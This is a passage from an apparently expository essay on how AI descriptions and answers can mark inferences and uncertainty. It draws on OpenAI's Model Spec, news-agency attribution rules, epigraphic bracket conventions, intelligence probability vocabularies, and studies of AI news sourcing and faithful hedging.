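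It is less clear how OpenAI's newest models treat guesses about people. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on disallowed requests that combine text and images, but doesn't mention ungrounded inference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats.

OpenAI's fullest guidance is in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks why a company called Acme wants to acquire another company. Simply stating a reason breaks the rules, and so does replying that it's hard to say and "all just speculation at this point". The approved answer reports what is known about Acme's interest, adds a reason that "might" also apply, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

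This works for Acme because there are news reports to draw on. A model that has only the memo could say only that a motive is possible and unconfirmed. Guessing about a manager is also riskier than guessing about a corporation. "The manager might be trying to shift blame" is hedged, but it still suggests an accusation to the reader, and nothing in the memo points to that motive over others. A model can reasonably list several motives if the user asks about them, but it should leave them out if the user asked only for a summary.

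When a user asks what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, OpenAI's Model Spec counts "You should ask her" as a violation, because it assumes the nurse is a woman and "your nurse" would work just as well. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, "It looks like ibuprofen" is a violation even though it is hedged, and so is "I can't answer that." The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine.

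OpenAI's general rule is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This becomes more important as the doubt grows and the consequences of a mistake get worse. But OpenAI describes those consequences as falling on the user. If a summary wrongly accuses the manager of shifting blame, the manager suffers, and the user may never notice. A describer who followed the rule literally would be too relaxed about such mistakes, which matter most here.

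OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible but isn't enough to decide when to guess, because it leaves out how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for motives because people often build them into their questions. Someone who asks "Why is this manager trying to shift blame?" assumes a motive that the memo leaves open. The Model Spec is a statement of aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and say OpenAI is still bringing its systems into closer alignment with it.

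Other companies' published rules are more general. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, which would count against stating flatly that someone acted "to shift blame". In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google warns against factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, which covers a false diagnosis more clearly than a false motive.

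### Refusing, guessing or describing the clue

A model that wrongly calls a surgeon a nurse mostly harms the surgeon, while one that refuses to discuss her harms whoever needed the description. Unlike sighted users, blind users can't look at the picture themselves, and blind people who tested an app based on GPT-4V repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces. OpenAI responded by working on ways to let the app describe a person's features without naming the person. It left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures, and whether blind users should get special treatment.

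Often the best option is to describe the visible clue and let the reader draw the conclusion. Asked what job the woman has, a model could answer, "I can't tell. She is wearing scrubs on a hospital ward, and her badge has turned over." The second sentence makes this far more useful than a refusal alone, and from it the reader also learns that the front of the badge would settle the question. Similarly, some Flickr30K workers took a bald man with crossed arms for a boss, but a model can describe just his appearance and posture.

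The same approach works for most relationships. "A man is helping a girl of about ten with her coat" gives a reader good reason to think they are father and daughter, and it is still accurate if he is her uncle or teacher. If the girl's T-shirt reads "My dad is the best" and the man's reads "Best dad", the model can quote the shirts, and few people would object if it also called him her father.

The choice of which clues to mention can imply what the describer avoids stating. "The memo gives dates for the other team's delivery but none for the manager's own work" is true but will probably make readers suspect the manager of shifting blame. A memo about a late delivery would normally give the dates of that delivery, so the omission may not be odd. The description is fairer without that sentence, unless the user wants to know who was responsible for the delay.

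A clue can also mean less to the reader than to the describer. "A loose blue V-necked top and matching trousers" stays closer to what is visible than "scrubs", but a reader who has never seen hospital clothing may not recognize it from that description. The describer can recognize the clothes with confidence, so she should use the more interpretive word, "scrubs".

Describing the clue does not help either when the truth itself would do harm. "Two men are holding hands" reveals almost as much to a hostile employer as "a couple". If the caption is for a public page and the men are incidental to the picture, it can describe the party and leave them out. But if one of the men is blind and asks what the photograph shows before he posts it, omitting the held hands would withhold the detail he may most need.

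## How journalists, analysts and editors mark what they did not witness

A reporter who reaches a burned house after the fire is out has to write about events she didn't see. She can look at the soot, but most of what readers want to know will come from other people. News agencies deal with this mainly through *attribution*, which means telling readers the source of a statement.

### From a flat statement to silence

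The Associated Press requires its staff to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves, and to do so in the same sentence as the fact. Reuters (2008) tells reporters to source every statement except established facts, information clearly in the public domain, and events that a Reuters journalist saw. They can also state the obvious without a source. For example, they can write that losing half its army is a serious blow to Rome without citing a military analyst.

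Suppose readers want to know where the fire started. The same sentence can run flat, carry an attribution or disappear:

| What the agency has | What it can publish |
|---|---|
| Its reporter was in the house and saw a pan catch fire | "The fire started in the kitchen." |
| The fire chief examined the house and told the reporter | "The fire started in the kitchen, fire chief Anna Berg said." |
| The chief has no finding yet, and a neighbour who won't give his name guesses that it was the kitchen | "Fire chief Anna Berg said she did not yet know where the fire started." |

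With the attribution in the second row, the agency claims only that the chief said where the fire started, which is still true if the fire actually started in the hall. The attribution also tells readers enough to decide how far to trust the statement, which is the reason Reuters' *Standards & Values* gives for it. But Reuters holds its reporters responsible for what they quote, even from a named source, so naming the chief doesn't excuse a reporter who has good reason to think she is wrong.

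The neighbour's guess fails AP's test for anonymous material, which must be information rather than opinion or speculation and must come from someone in a position to know. The sentence that replaces it identifies what is unknown and who doesn't know it. Reuters dislikes "it was not known who planted the bomb", because the bomber certainly knows and often only the reporter doesn't. A model makes the same mistake when it writes "it is unclear whether the man is sitting". "The picture doesn't show his legs" is more accurate, because whether he was sitting may be clear to anyone who was there.

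Reuters wants an accusation to begin with its source, as in "Gallic leader Vercingetorix accused Emperor Julius Caesar of genocide". If the source comes last, the reader first takes the genocide as fact and learns only afterwards that an enemy alleged it.

### Captions by someone who was there

Picture captions get a stricter rule. Reuters' *Guide to Operations* tells photographers to explain only what they witnessed and to make no assumptions about what might have happened, "even when a situation seems likely". Other information needs a source unless the photographer is certain of it. The guide also rules out guesses about thoughts, such as a caption in which the footballer David Beckham "ponders his future" after England's exit from the World Cup. He probably did at some point, but the photographer couldn't know that he was doing so in that picture.

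A later version, Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism*, adds the example of a rally for same-sex marriage. Someone marching there is likely to support same-sex marriage, but a caption may not suggest that the marcher is gay. The handbook also covers captions that accuse someone without stating anything false. If a caption about bank fraud runs under a picture of an ordinary customer leaving a bank, readers will connect the two.

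One of the guide's model captions, from the 1999 war over Kosovo, describes a man lying dead in a street in the Serbian town of Nis after a NATO air raid. Its second sentence explains that the Yugoslav army took journalists to see damage "it said the raid caused" to two residential areas and a hospital. The caption presents the body as observed, attributes the cause of the damage to the army, and identifies who chose what the photographer got to see. It is less precise about how the man died. "After" gives only the order of events, but most readers will conclude that the raid killed him.

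These rules don't transfer directly to a model, because a photographer knows more than the photograph shows. She saw the legs of the man on the corner, so she can report that he was standing, while a model given only the picture has to infer it. News captions often include names, causes and death tolls that came from outside the frame. *What is required in captions?*, from the competition organiser World Press Photo, requires attribution for such details, as when more than ten people died in an accident "according to police". A model that imitated these captions without the reporting behind them would have to invent the attribution.

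A photographer also loses less by following the strict rule. If she doesn't know why a woman is crying, she can ask, and her editor can phone her for details. A model usually can't ask anyone in the picture, so whatever it leaves out stays missing. That seems a good reason to let models make some inferences that Reuters would forbid, as long as readers can recognise them as inferences.

### "Do not add"

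Writers of longer journalism have had the same argument over scenes and dialogue. In *The Line Between Fact and Fiction*, published in *Creative Nonfiction*, the writing teacher Roy Peter Clark proposes two rules for anything presented as nonfiction, "Do not add" and "Do not deceive". The first rests on a distinction he takes from John Hersey, who wrote *Hiroshima*. A journalist who gathers ten facts and uses nine may distort the story but is still doing journalism, while one who adds an invented quotation is writing fiction.

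Clark retells a story from 1934 about a young reporter whose article was full of direct quotation, although most of the action was over before he got the assignment. The reporter explained that the main facts were correct, so he saw no harm in inventing the conversation "as I thought it must have taken place". This was a kind of default reasoning, since people in such situations normally say such things and he had no evidence that these people hadn't. But a default can support at most the gist of a conversation, not its exact words, and readers would have taken the quotation marks to mean that somebody had heard those words.

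Reporters can describe scenes they didn't witness without inventing them, by reconstructing them from interviews, letters and records. Poynter's *Attribution and Sourcing* (2003) lists a range of professional opinion on how much of this sourcing to show. The strictest view is that a reporter should attribute everything she doesn't know first-hand to a named source. The most relaxed view is that constant attribution clutters a reconstructed scene, and that the reporter's job is to verify the events.

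The relaxed view is defensible when the evidence is strong. If three people who were in the room agree on what happened, adding "she said", "he recalled" or "according to the minutes" to every sentence may tell the reader little. The view is harder to defend when the evidence is thin. Clark describes trying to re-create a scene in a Spanish hospital room, years later, from one woman's memory of her husband's illness, and he leaves open how to do it properly. He points out that people also invent things when they remember, so a reporter who writes up a memory as a scene can lend authority to "a kind of fiction".

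He is stricter about thoughts. He holds that a writer may describe what someone was thinking only after interviewing that person about it, and that the evidence should be stronger than usual because nobody else can observe a thought. Under this rule, a model could write that a manager sent a memo to shift blame only if the manager had said so. Journalists who are willing to infer a lie from circumstantial evidence are less strict.

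The defence of the relaxed view is that a reporter who leaves out attributions still has notes, which an editor can ask to see. A model that rewrites a transcript as a story can't use that defence. If it has only the transcript, it has no source for any gesture or tone of voice that the transcript doesn't record.

Some authors put a general warning at the front of the book. In his note to *Midnight in the Garden of Good and Evil*, John Berendt admits to "storytelling liberties", particularly with the timing of events. Clark thinks such a warning is inadequate. One problem is that readers can't tell which passages it applies to. In a later column for Poynter (2016), he quotes a writer who compares small inventions to a spoonful of filth in a sandwich, which ruins the whole sandwich unless you know where it is and can eat around it. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under a machine-written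 summary has the same defect as Berendt's note. G. Wayne Miller did better in a book about heart surgeons by using quotation marks only for words he had heard or seen in writing. He paraphrased all other speech, so readers could tell the two apart on every page.

### Brackets around missing letters

Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions mark their additions letter by letter. Under the Leiden conventions, which classicists agreed on in 1931, square brackets enclose letters that are lost from the stone and that the editor has restored. Suppose a Roman tombstone has a hole in the middle of a line. The editor might print

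*vix[it an]nis XX*

which means "lived 20 years". The stone preserves *vix* and *nis XX*, and the editor supplied the rest. Round brackets do a different job. In *vix(it)*, nothing is missing from the stone, but the cutter abbreviated the word and the editor has written it out. A dot under a letter warns that the surviving traces, taken alone, could belong to another letter. If the editor can't restore a gap, she leaves it open and shows its length with dots or dashes.

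Restoring *vixit annis* is a very safe inference because the phrase appears on countless Roman tombstones. If the hole had destroyed the number instead, that knowledge would not help, since Romans died at every age. An editor who printed *vixit annis [XX]* would be making up the XX. Yet both restorations would have the same brackets, which show exactly where the editor's contribution begins and ends but not how well supported it is. For that, readers need a question mark inside the brackets or the editor's notes.

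Readers also have to treat bracketed text as the editor's conjecture. In 1989 the ancient historian Ernst Badian published a warning against writing "history from square brackets". An editor might think that a broken decree belongs to the reign of a certain king and restore the king's name in the gap. A later historian then cites the decree as evidence of what that king did. The argument is circular, and if a translation has dropped the brackets, someone who reads only the translation can't tell. The invented allergy that is copied from one medical note to the next is the same mistake, except that the scribe's note never had brackets to mark what was added.

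Aeneas, an AI system that Google DeepMind and several universities presented in *Nature* in July 2025, restores and dates Latin inscriptions. It gives historians a ranked list of possible restorations instead of a single text. For gaps of up to ten letters, the right restoration was among its first 20 suggestions 73% of the time, and 58% of the time when the length of the gap was unknown. Such a list is useful to a specialist who can weigh 20 candidates, but it would be a poor basis for printing the top suggestion as if it were on the stone, since the right answer may be lower on the list or missing.

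It also retrieves similar inscriptions, so a historian can judge whether they support the restoration. In a study with 23 historians, these parallels were useful starting points for research in 90% of cases. It gives dates as a probability distribution over decades. For the *Res Gestae*, Augustus's account of his own achievements, the distribution had two peaks, one in the last decade BC and one between about AD 10 and 20. Scholars are divided between much the same dates, which a single best guess would not have shown.

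Training a restoration system also risks Badian's circle. If developers strip the brackets from the published editions they train it on, the system will learn editors' guesses as if they were text preserved on the stones.

### Evidence, assumption and judgment

American intelligence analysts have to show both how strong a conclusion is and what it depends on. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires reports to distinguish the underlying information from the analysts' assumptions and judgments. An invented example shows the difference:

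| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Information | Satellite images from 3 May show twelve lorries outside a factory that had stood empty since January. |
| Assumption | Lorries of this type come to collect finished goods. |
| Judgment | The factory has probably restarted production. |
| What would change the judgment | Images of workers loading the machinery onto the lorries |

This is close to the test for a default. The lorries are the clue, the assumption is the default, and the last row describes a possible defeater. Analysts must state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it is wrong.

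For likelihood, analysts choose from a fixed vocabulary:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

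ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, since a reader might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. Adjacent probability bands share an end point, so a 95% chance that a woman in scrubs is a nurse could be either "very likely" or "almost certain". No term covers 0% or 100%.

Institutions define the same probability words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, reserves "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, so an American intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely" but a climate scientist would not. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that official vocabularies vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. If a model used the ICD 203 terms without printing the percentages, only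 readers who already knew that scale would understand what the terms meant.

Analysts also report their *confidence*, meaning how much they trust the basis for a judgment. Someone who has examined an ordinary coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. The same person might also put the chance that an unfamiliar politician will resign at 50%, but with low confidence, because one reliable news report could move the figure to 90%. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

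The separation has not worked well. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, NIU (2024), which draws on information up to April 2019, ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels. Agencies agreed on "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also questions whether the two scales are independent, since the same facts affect both. It gives the example of a report that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, a judgment in which the analysts have low confidence. That makes no sense, because analysts with such weak grounds should not be almost certain. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for the judgment and letters for the quality of the sources, but later dropped the experiment.

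Still, the two scales help show what a judgment is based on. A hedge in a caption, such as "probably a nurse", doesn't show whether the guess comes from a blurred badge or only from a base rate.

Unlike the caption rules, ICD 203 also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This difference makes sense because officials ask analysts for judgments, while people expect a news photograph's caption to state facts. Users ask models for both judgments and factual descriptions, so whether a model should offer a marked judgment about the factory or only describe the lorries depends on the request.

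### Naming the clue

A reporter can attribute a claim to the person who made it. When a model infers that a woman is a nurse, there is no such person to name, and "according to this model" would add nothing because the reader already knows where the description came from. But the description can include the clue behind the inference, as in "her badge suggests that she is a nurse", or better, "her badge reads 'Registered Nurse'".

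Stating the clue behind an inference lets the reader check the inference against what she knows. If she works at the hospital and knows that students there wear old staff badges, she can doubt the inference for a reason the model could not have known. If she can see the picture, she also knows where to look. The word "probably" reveals that the describer has doubts, but the reader can do little with it except trust the claim a bit less.

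A description has to name the specific clue behind an inference. "The context suggests" and "the scene indicates" are as vague as "informed sources", which Reuters bans on the grounds that it would never quote uninformed sources. Reuters is also wary of verbs such as "hinted", "implied" and "suggested" when a person is the subject, because they present the reporter's interpretation as something the speaker did. "The manager suggests that the other team was careless" has this fault if the manager only gave two dates.

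Naming a clue can also make a weak claim look better supported than it is. "His crossed arms suggest that he is her boss" sounds like reasoning, and a blind reader may assume that the describer saw something telling in the arms. Reuters warns its reporters, in coverage of killings, that a type of uniform or dress doesn't prove anyone's religion or nationality. Naming the clothes in "his clothes suggest that he is a Muslim" wouldn't make that claim any better supported. One remedy is to delete the inference and check whether a sensible reader would draw it from the clue alone. The badge alone will make readers think of a nurse, but the crossed arms alone won't make them think of a boss, so the description shouldn't call him one.

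Ordinary attribution can also be empty. AP bans its reporters from citing unnamed "diplomats" or "analysts" for common views that a named source could easily provide. "Experts believe" in a machine-written answer is just as empty if the model isn't drawing on any particular expert. False attribution is worst. If a memo contains no evidence of a manager's motive, "According to the memo, the manager wanted to shift blame" is worse than the same claim with no attribution, because readers will assume the evidence is in the memo and have less reason to check.

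Naming clues also adds words. A description that gave grounds for "standing", "corner" and "coat" would be unreadable, so the defenders of uncluttered narrative have a point here too. It makes sense to name clues only for inferences that a reader might dispute or act on, much as AP requires attribution only for disputable facts.

### How AI assistants credit the news

When an assistant answers a question about the news, it does have sources to name, so the agencies' rules apply almost unchanged. In tests from 2025, assistants often broke those rules.

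In a BBC study published in February 2025, journalists assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. The assistants had access to BBC articles. The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article cited. In an answer about the Middle East, Perplexity described Iran as showing "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive". It cited a BBC article that used neither word, so the added opinion appeared to be the BBC's.

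Gemini made the opposite mistake about Lucy Letby, a British nurse whom a jury convicted in 2023 of murdering seven babies. It told the user that each person had to decide whether to believe she was guilty, and didn't mention the convictions. Some experts dispute them, but the verdict is public record. An assistant that doesn't want to assert her guilt can attribute the finding to the jury.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study. Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers by the same four assistants, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Serious failures to separate opinion from fact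 were less common than serious sourcing problems.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other assistants in fewer than 25%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any one product. In the BBC's own part of the work, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

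Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on a simpler task in March 2025. Its researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 answers wrong. Of the 200 links that Grok 3 supplied, 154 led to error pages. A working link to the wrong article is more dangerous than a broken one because it is harder to discover and many readers will take its presence as proof.

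A link to the right article may support only part of a sentence. Suppose an assistant writes, "The company postponed its launch to avoid competing with a rival," and links to a report that mentions only the postponement. The assistant supplied the motive, but the link makes it look as if the newspaper reported it. An editor of inscriptions would have put brackets around such an addition. The assistant could separate it from the reported fact by placing the link directly after "postponed its launch" and starting a new sentence for the motive: "A rival's product came out that week, which may be why."

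## Whether models' hedges match their confidence

When an assistant writes that a rival's product "may be why" a company postponed its launch, "may" is a hedge because it signals less than full commitment. Hedges such as "might", "possibly" and "probably" indicate how likely a claim is. "Must" and "apparently" instead signal that the speaker didn't observe what she is reporting.

### "It must be raining"

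Someone who looks out at pouring rain will say "It's raining". "It must be raining" would be odd, as von Fintel and Gillies point out in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!* (2010). If she instead sees people coming in with wet umbrellas, she can say either, even if she knows that only rain could have made them wet. So "must" signals that she inferred the rain.

Many linguists consider "must" weaker than a flat statement, and "The keys must be in the kitchen drawer" does sound less sure than "The keys are in the kitchen drawer". Von Fintel and Gillies argue that the only difference is that "must" marks a claim as inferred rather than directly observed. If a ball is in one of three boxes and two are empty, "It must be in the third" expresses no doubt, and "It must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" sounds like a contradiction.

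The linguist Daniel Lassiter answered with examples from real texts. In one, the speedometer of an old Mustang shows 38,000 miles, and the writer comments that "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Von Fintel and Gillies reply in *Still going strong* (2021) that such a writer has started to consider possibilities he was ignoring a moment earlier. They may be right, but that also makes "must" a poor way to express doubt. Readers can tell from "He must be a chef" that someone inferred the man's job from clues, but they may disagree about whether it leaves room for error. "He is probably a chef, judging by his hat and apron" makes both the inference and the doubt clear.

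"Must" doesn't suit information learned from other people. Someone who read in a book that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 wouldn't say that it must have taken place then. Von Fintel and Gillies think "apparently" fits such reports better. Readers could therefore take the caption "apparently a nurse" to mean that somebody told the describer so.

Readers also need to know how much of a sentence a hedge covers. "A woman, probably a nurse, is adjusting a drip" expresses doubt only about her job. "The picture probably shows a nurse adjusting a drip" could express doubt about the job, the drip or both. A warning at the end of a paragraph covers every sentence in it.

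### Twenty more answers

Knowing what "probably" means doesn't show whether a model uses it at the right times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response *faithful* if its wording matches the model's own confidence. To estimate that confidence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and count the answers that contradict the original claim:

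*C* = 1 − contradicting answers / all resampled answers

They call the strength of the wording its *decisiveness*, *D*. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the response. They had another model, Google's Gemini Ultra, estimate it, and its estimates mostly agreed with a survey of how people understand such phrases. A response is faithful to the extent that the two numbers are close, averaged over its *n* claims:

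faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*D* − *C*|

Suppose a model answers a question about the woman in scrubs with "She is a nurse". Asked 20 more times, it calls her a nurse 12 times and a doctor 8 times, so its confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.4 above the model's confidence, so the response scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If readers take "probably a nurse" to mean about 70%, that wording would score 0.9. "There is a slim chance that she is a nurse", at 20%, would also score 0.6, because the formula penalizes too much doubt and too little doubt equally.

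A model that never hedges can still score well on this measure if its answers rarely vary. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten groups by confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because its score in each group equals its confidence there, and those confidences average one half.

In one test, five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, answered short factual questions. Without special instructions the models never hedged, and their scores for matching hedges to confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, GPT-4 scored up to 0.63 and Gemini Ultra up to 0.70. Even then, the models often hedged answers that they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that varied between attempts.

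### Faithfulness and calibration

*Calibration* compares confidence with the truth instead. A model is calibrated if 60% of the claims it makes with 60% confidence are true, 90% of those it makes with 90% confidence are true, and so on.

A model can be calibrated without being informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A model needs *discrimination* for that, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

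Faithfulness and calibration can also conflict. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a conspiracy theory from its training text and repeats it every time. Stating the theory without a hedge would be perfectly faithful. Calibration would require a hedge, but that would misrepresent the model's confidence in its answer.

Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness because it is easier to achieve. A model can't always tell which of its answers are false, but in principle it has access to how much its answers vary. Their 2026 paper shows what is lost when a model withholds doubtful answers instead of hedging them. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and separates its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as researchers usually find. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct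 ones. With faithful hedges, it could give all its answers and mark the doubtful ones.

This is a good argument for hedging when the alternative is a refusal. It is weaker for descriptions, where a model unsure of a woman's job can write "a woman in scrubs" instead.

### Hedges rated by people

To score hedges, researchers have to turn words into numbers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four leading models write sentences at five levels of confidence, such as "I'm pretty sure Ken Noda was 20" and "Maybe Ken Noda was 20". Five people rated each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100. Tao and colleagues then trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the scoring method from Yona and colleagues (2024).

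Those 7 points understate how much readers differ. Before averaging, Tao and colleagues discarded ratings too far from the mean for that level of confidence, which removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings. Some came from careless workers, but others may have come from careful people who understood the words differently. Tao and colleagues note that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%. The program also learned from ratings that passed this filter, which gave it an advantage over GPT-5. Even so, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has since used the ratings as a guide for scoring hedges.

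They used the program to measure how well the hedges of a range of models matched the correctness of their answers on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between how sure the answers sound and how often they are right. It would be 0.47 if every answer sounded 97% certain and half were correct. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer sounds surer than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

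| Model | Calibration error, plain question | Calibration error, told to hedge | Discrimination, plain question | Discrimination, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Instructing the models to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5, whose hedges improved when it reasoned for longer before answering.

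Tao and colleagues present this as evidence against the earlier finding that prompting does little, but the two papers measured different things. A model that hedges whenever a question contains an obscure name will often hedge wrong answers, since obscure questions are hard. Its hedges will then better match whether its answers are correct, even if those answers don't vary. So the instruction may have made hedges more useful without making them reflect the model's confidence much better.

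### Training a model on its own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, went beyond prompting. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creates training examples from a model's own answers, so nobody has to know which answers are correct. It has five steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into its separate claims.
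3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how many of its other answers contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that fits the confidence, using a table that draws on research into how people understand such words.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from the factual quiz PopQA, and skipped the second step because nearly all the answers made a single claim. One of their examples is "Who pushed Big Bird?" Suppose six of the ten answers name Elmo, three Grover and one Oscar. Each Elmo answer agrees with five of the other nine, a confidence of 0.56, so it becomes "It is likely that Elmo pushed Big Bird." Each Grover answer agrees with two of the other nine, or 0.22, which corresponds to "unlikely" in the table. The Oscar answer agrees with none and becomes "impossible". They then train the model on all ten sentences, so it should still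 name Elmo about 60% of the time, but with a hedge that matches its confidence.

The faithfulness scores on PopQA rose substantially for all three small open models:

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Told to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After training | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B also reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell slightly, for example from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA. Eikema and colleagues report that *MetaFaith* (2025), which relies on prompts alone, brings only slight improvements.

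The trained model's answers can be strange, though. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A person in that position would say she didn't know. More than half of OLMo 2 13B's answers to the PopQA test questions used "impossible" or "almost impossible". Such answers score well because a decisiveness near zero matches a confidence near zero.

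Wording that matches a model's low confidence can be misleading in a description. If a model's answers about a woman's job vary between nurse, vet, dentist, beautician and so on, its confidence in each is very low. "It is impossible that she is a nurse" would count as matching that confidence, but readers would take it as information about the woman. The varied answers show only that the model has no stable view, which "I can't tell what her job is" would express better.

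### Turning numbers into words

A model could hedge badly because it misjudges its own confidence or because it chooses the wrong words for it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested only the choice of words. They gave nine models simulated predictions, each a list of 100 probabilities for an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction. For each prediction, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also picked one of seven for how certain the prediction was, much as intelligence analysts report likelihood and confidence separately.

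The score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and chose the same phrases every time it received the same numbers. No other model scored above 0.78. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and every model scored below 0.40. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the underlying values directly didn't help, so the difficulty wasn't in working out the numbers from the list.

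For an event with a probability near 55%, the certainty test's settings imply a typical spread of about 7 percentage points in the least certain predictions and under 2 in the most certain. None of these predictions is "completely uncertain", so a sensible model would not use that phrase and would lose points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases against the actual spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

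A model might use hedges in its own way, but consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, readers could in principle learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, again estimated from repeated answers, over all the sentences containing it. They did this separately for each of 11 sets of questions and tasks.

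The hedges' meanings shifted from one task to another. Using GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge in one task to predict its confidence in new sentences gave an error of 0.11 when the sentences came from the same task and 0.26 when they came from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its different hedges also stood for nearly the same confidence, which made its confidence easier to predict.

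The order of the hedges looked more stable than their values when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. On a scale where 1 means the same order in every task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.88. When they left unhedged sentences out, the scores fell to 0.39 and 0.27. For these two models, the difference between a hedged and an unhedged sentence is therefore more reliable than the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

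None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Researchers are also still working on training, for example in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

### When every answer repeats the same guess

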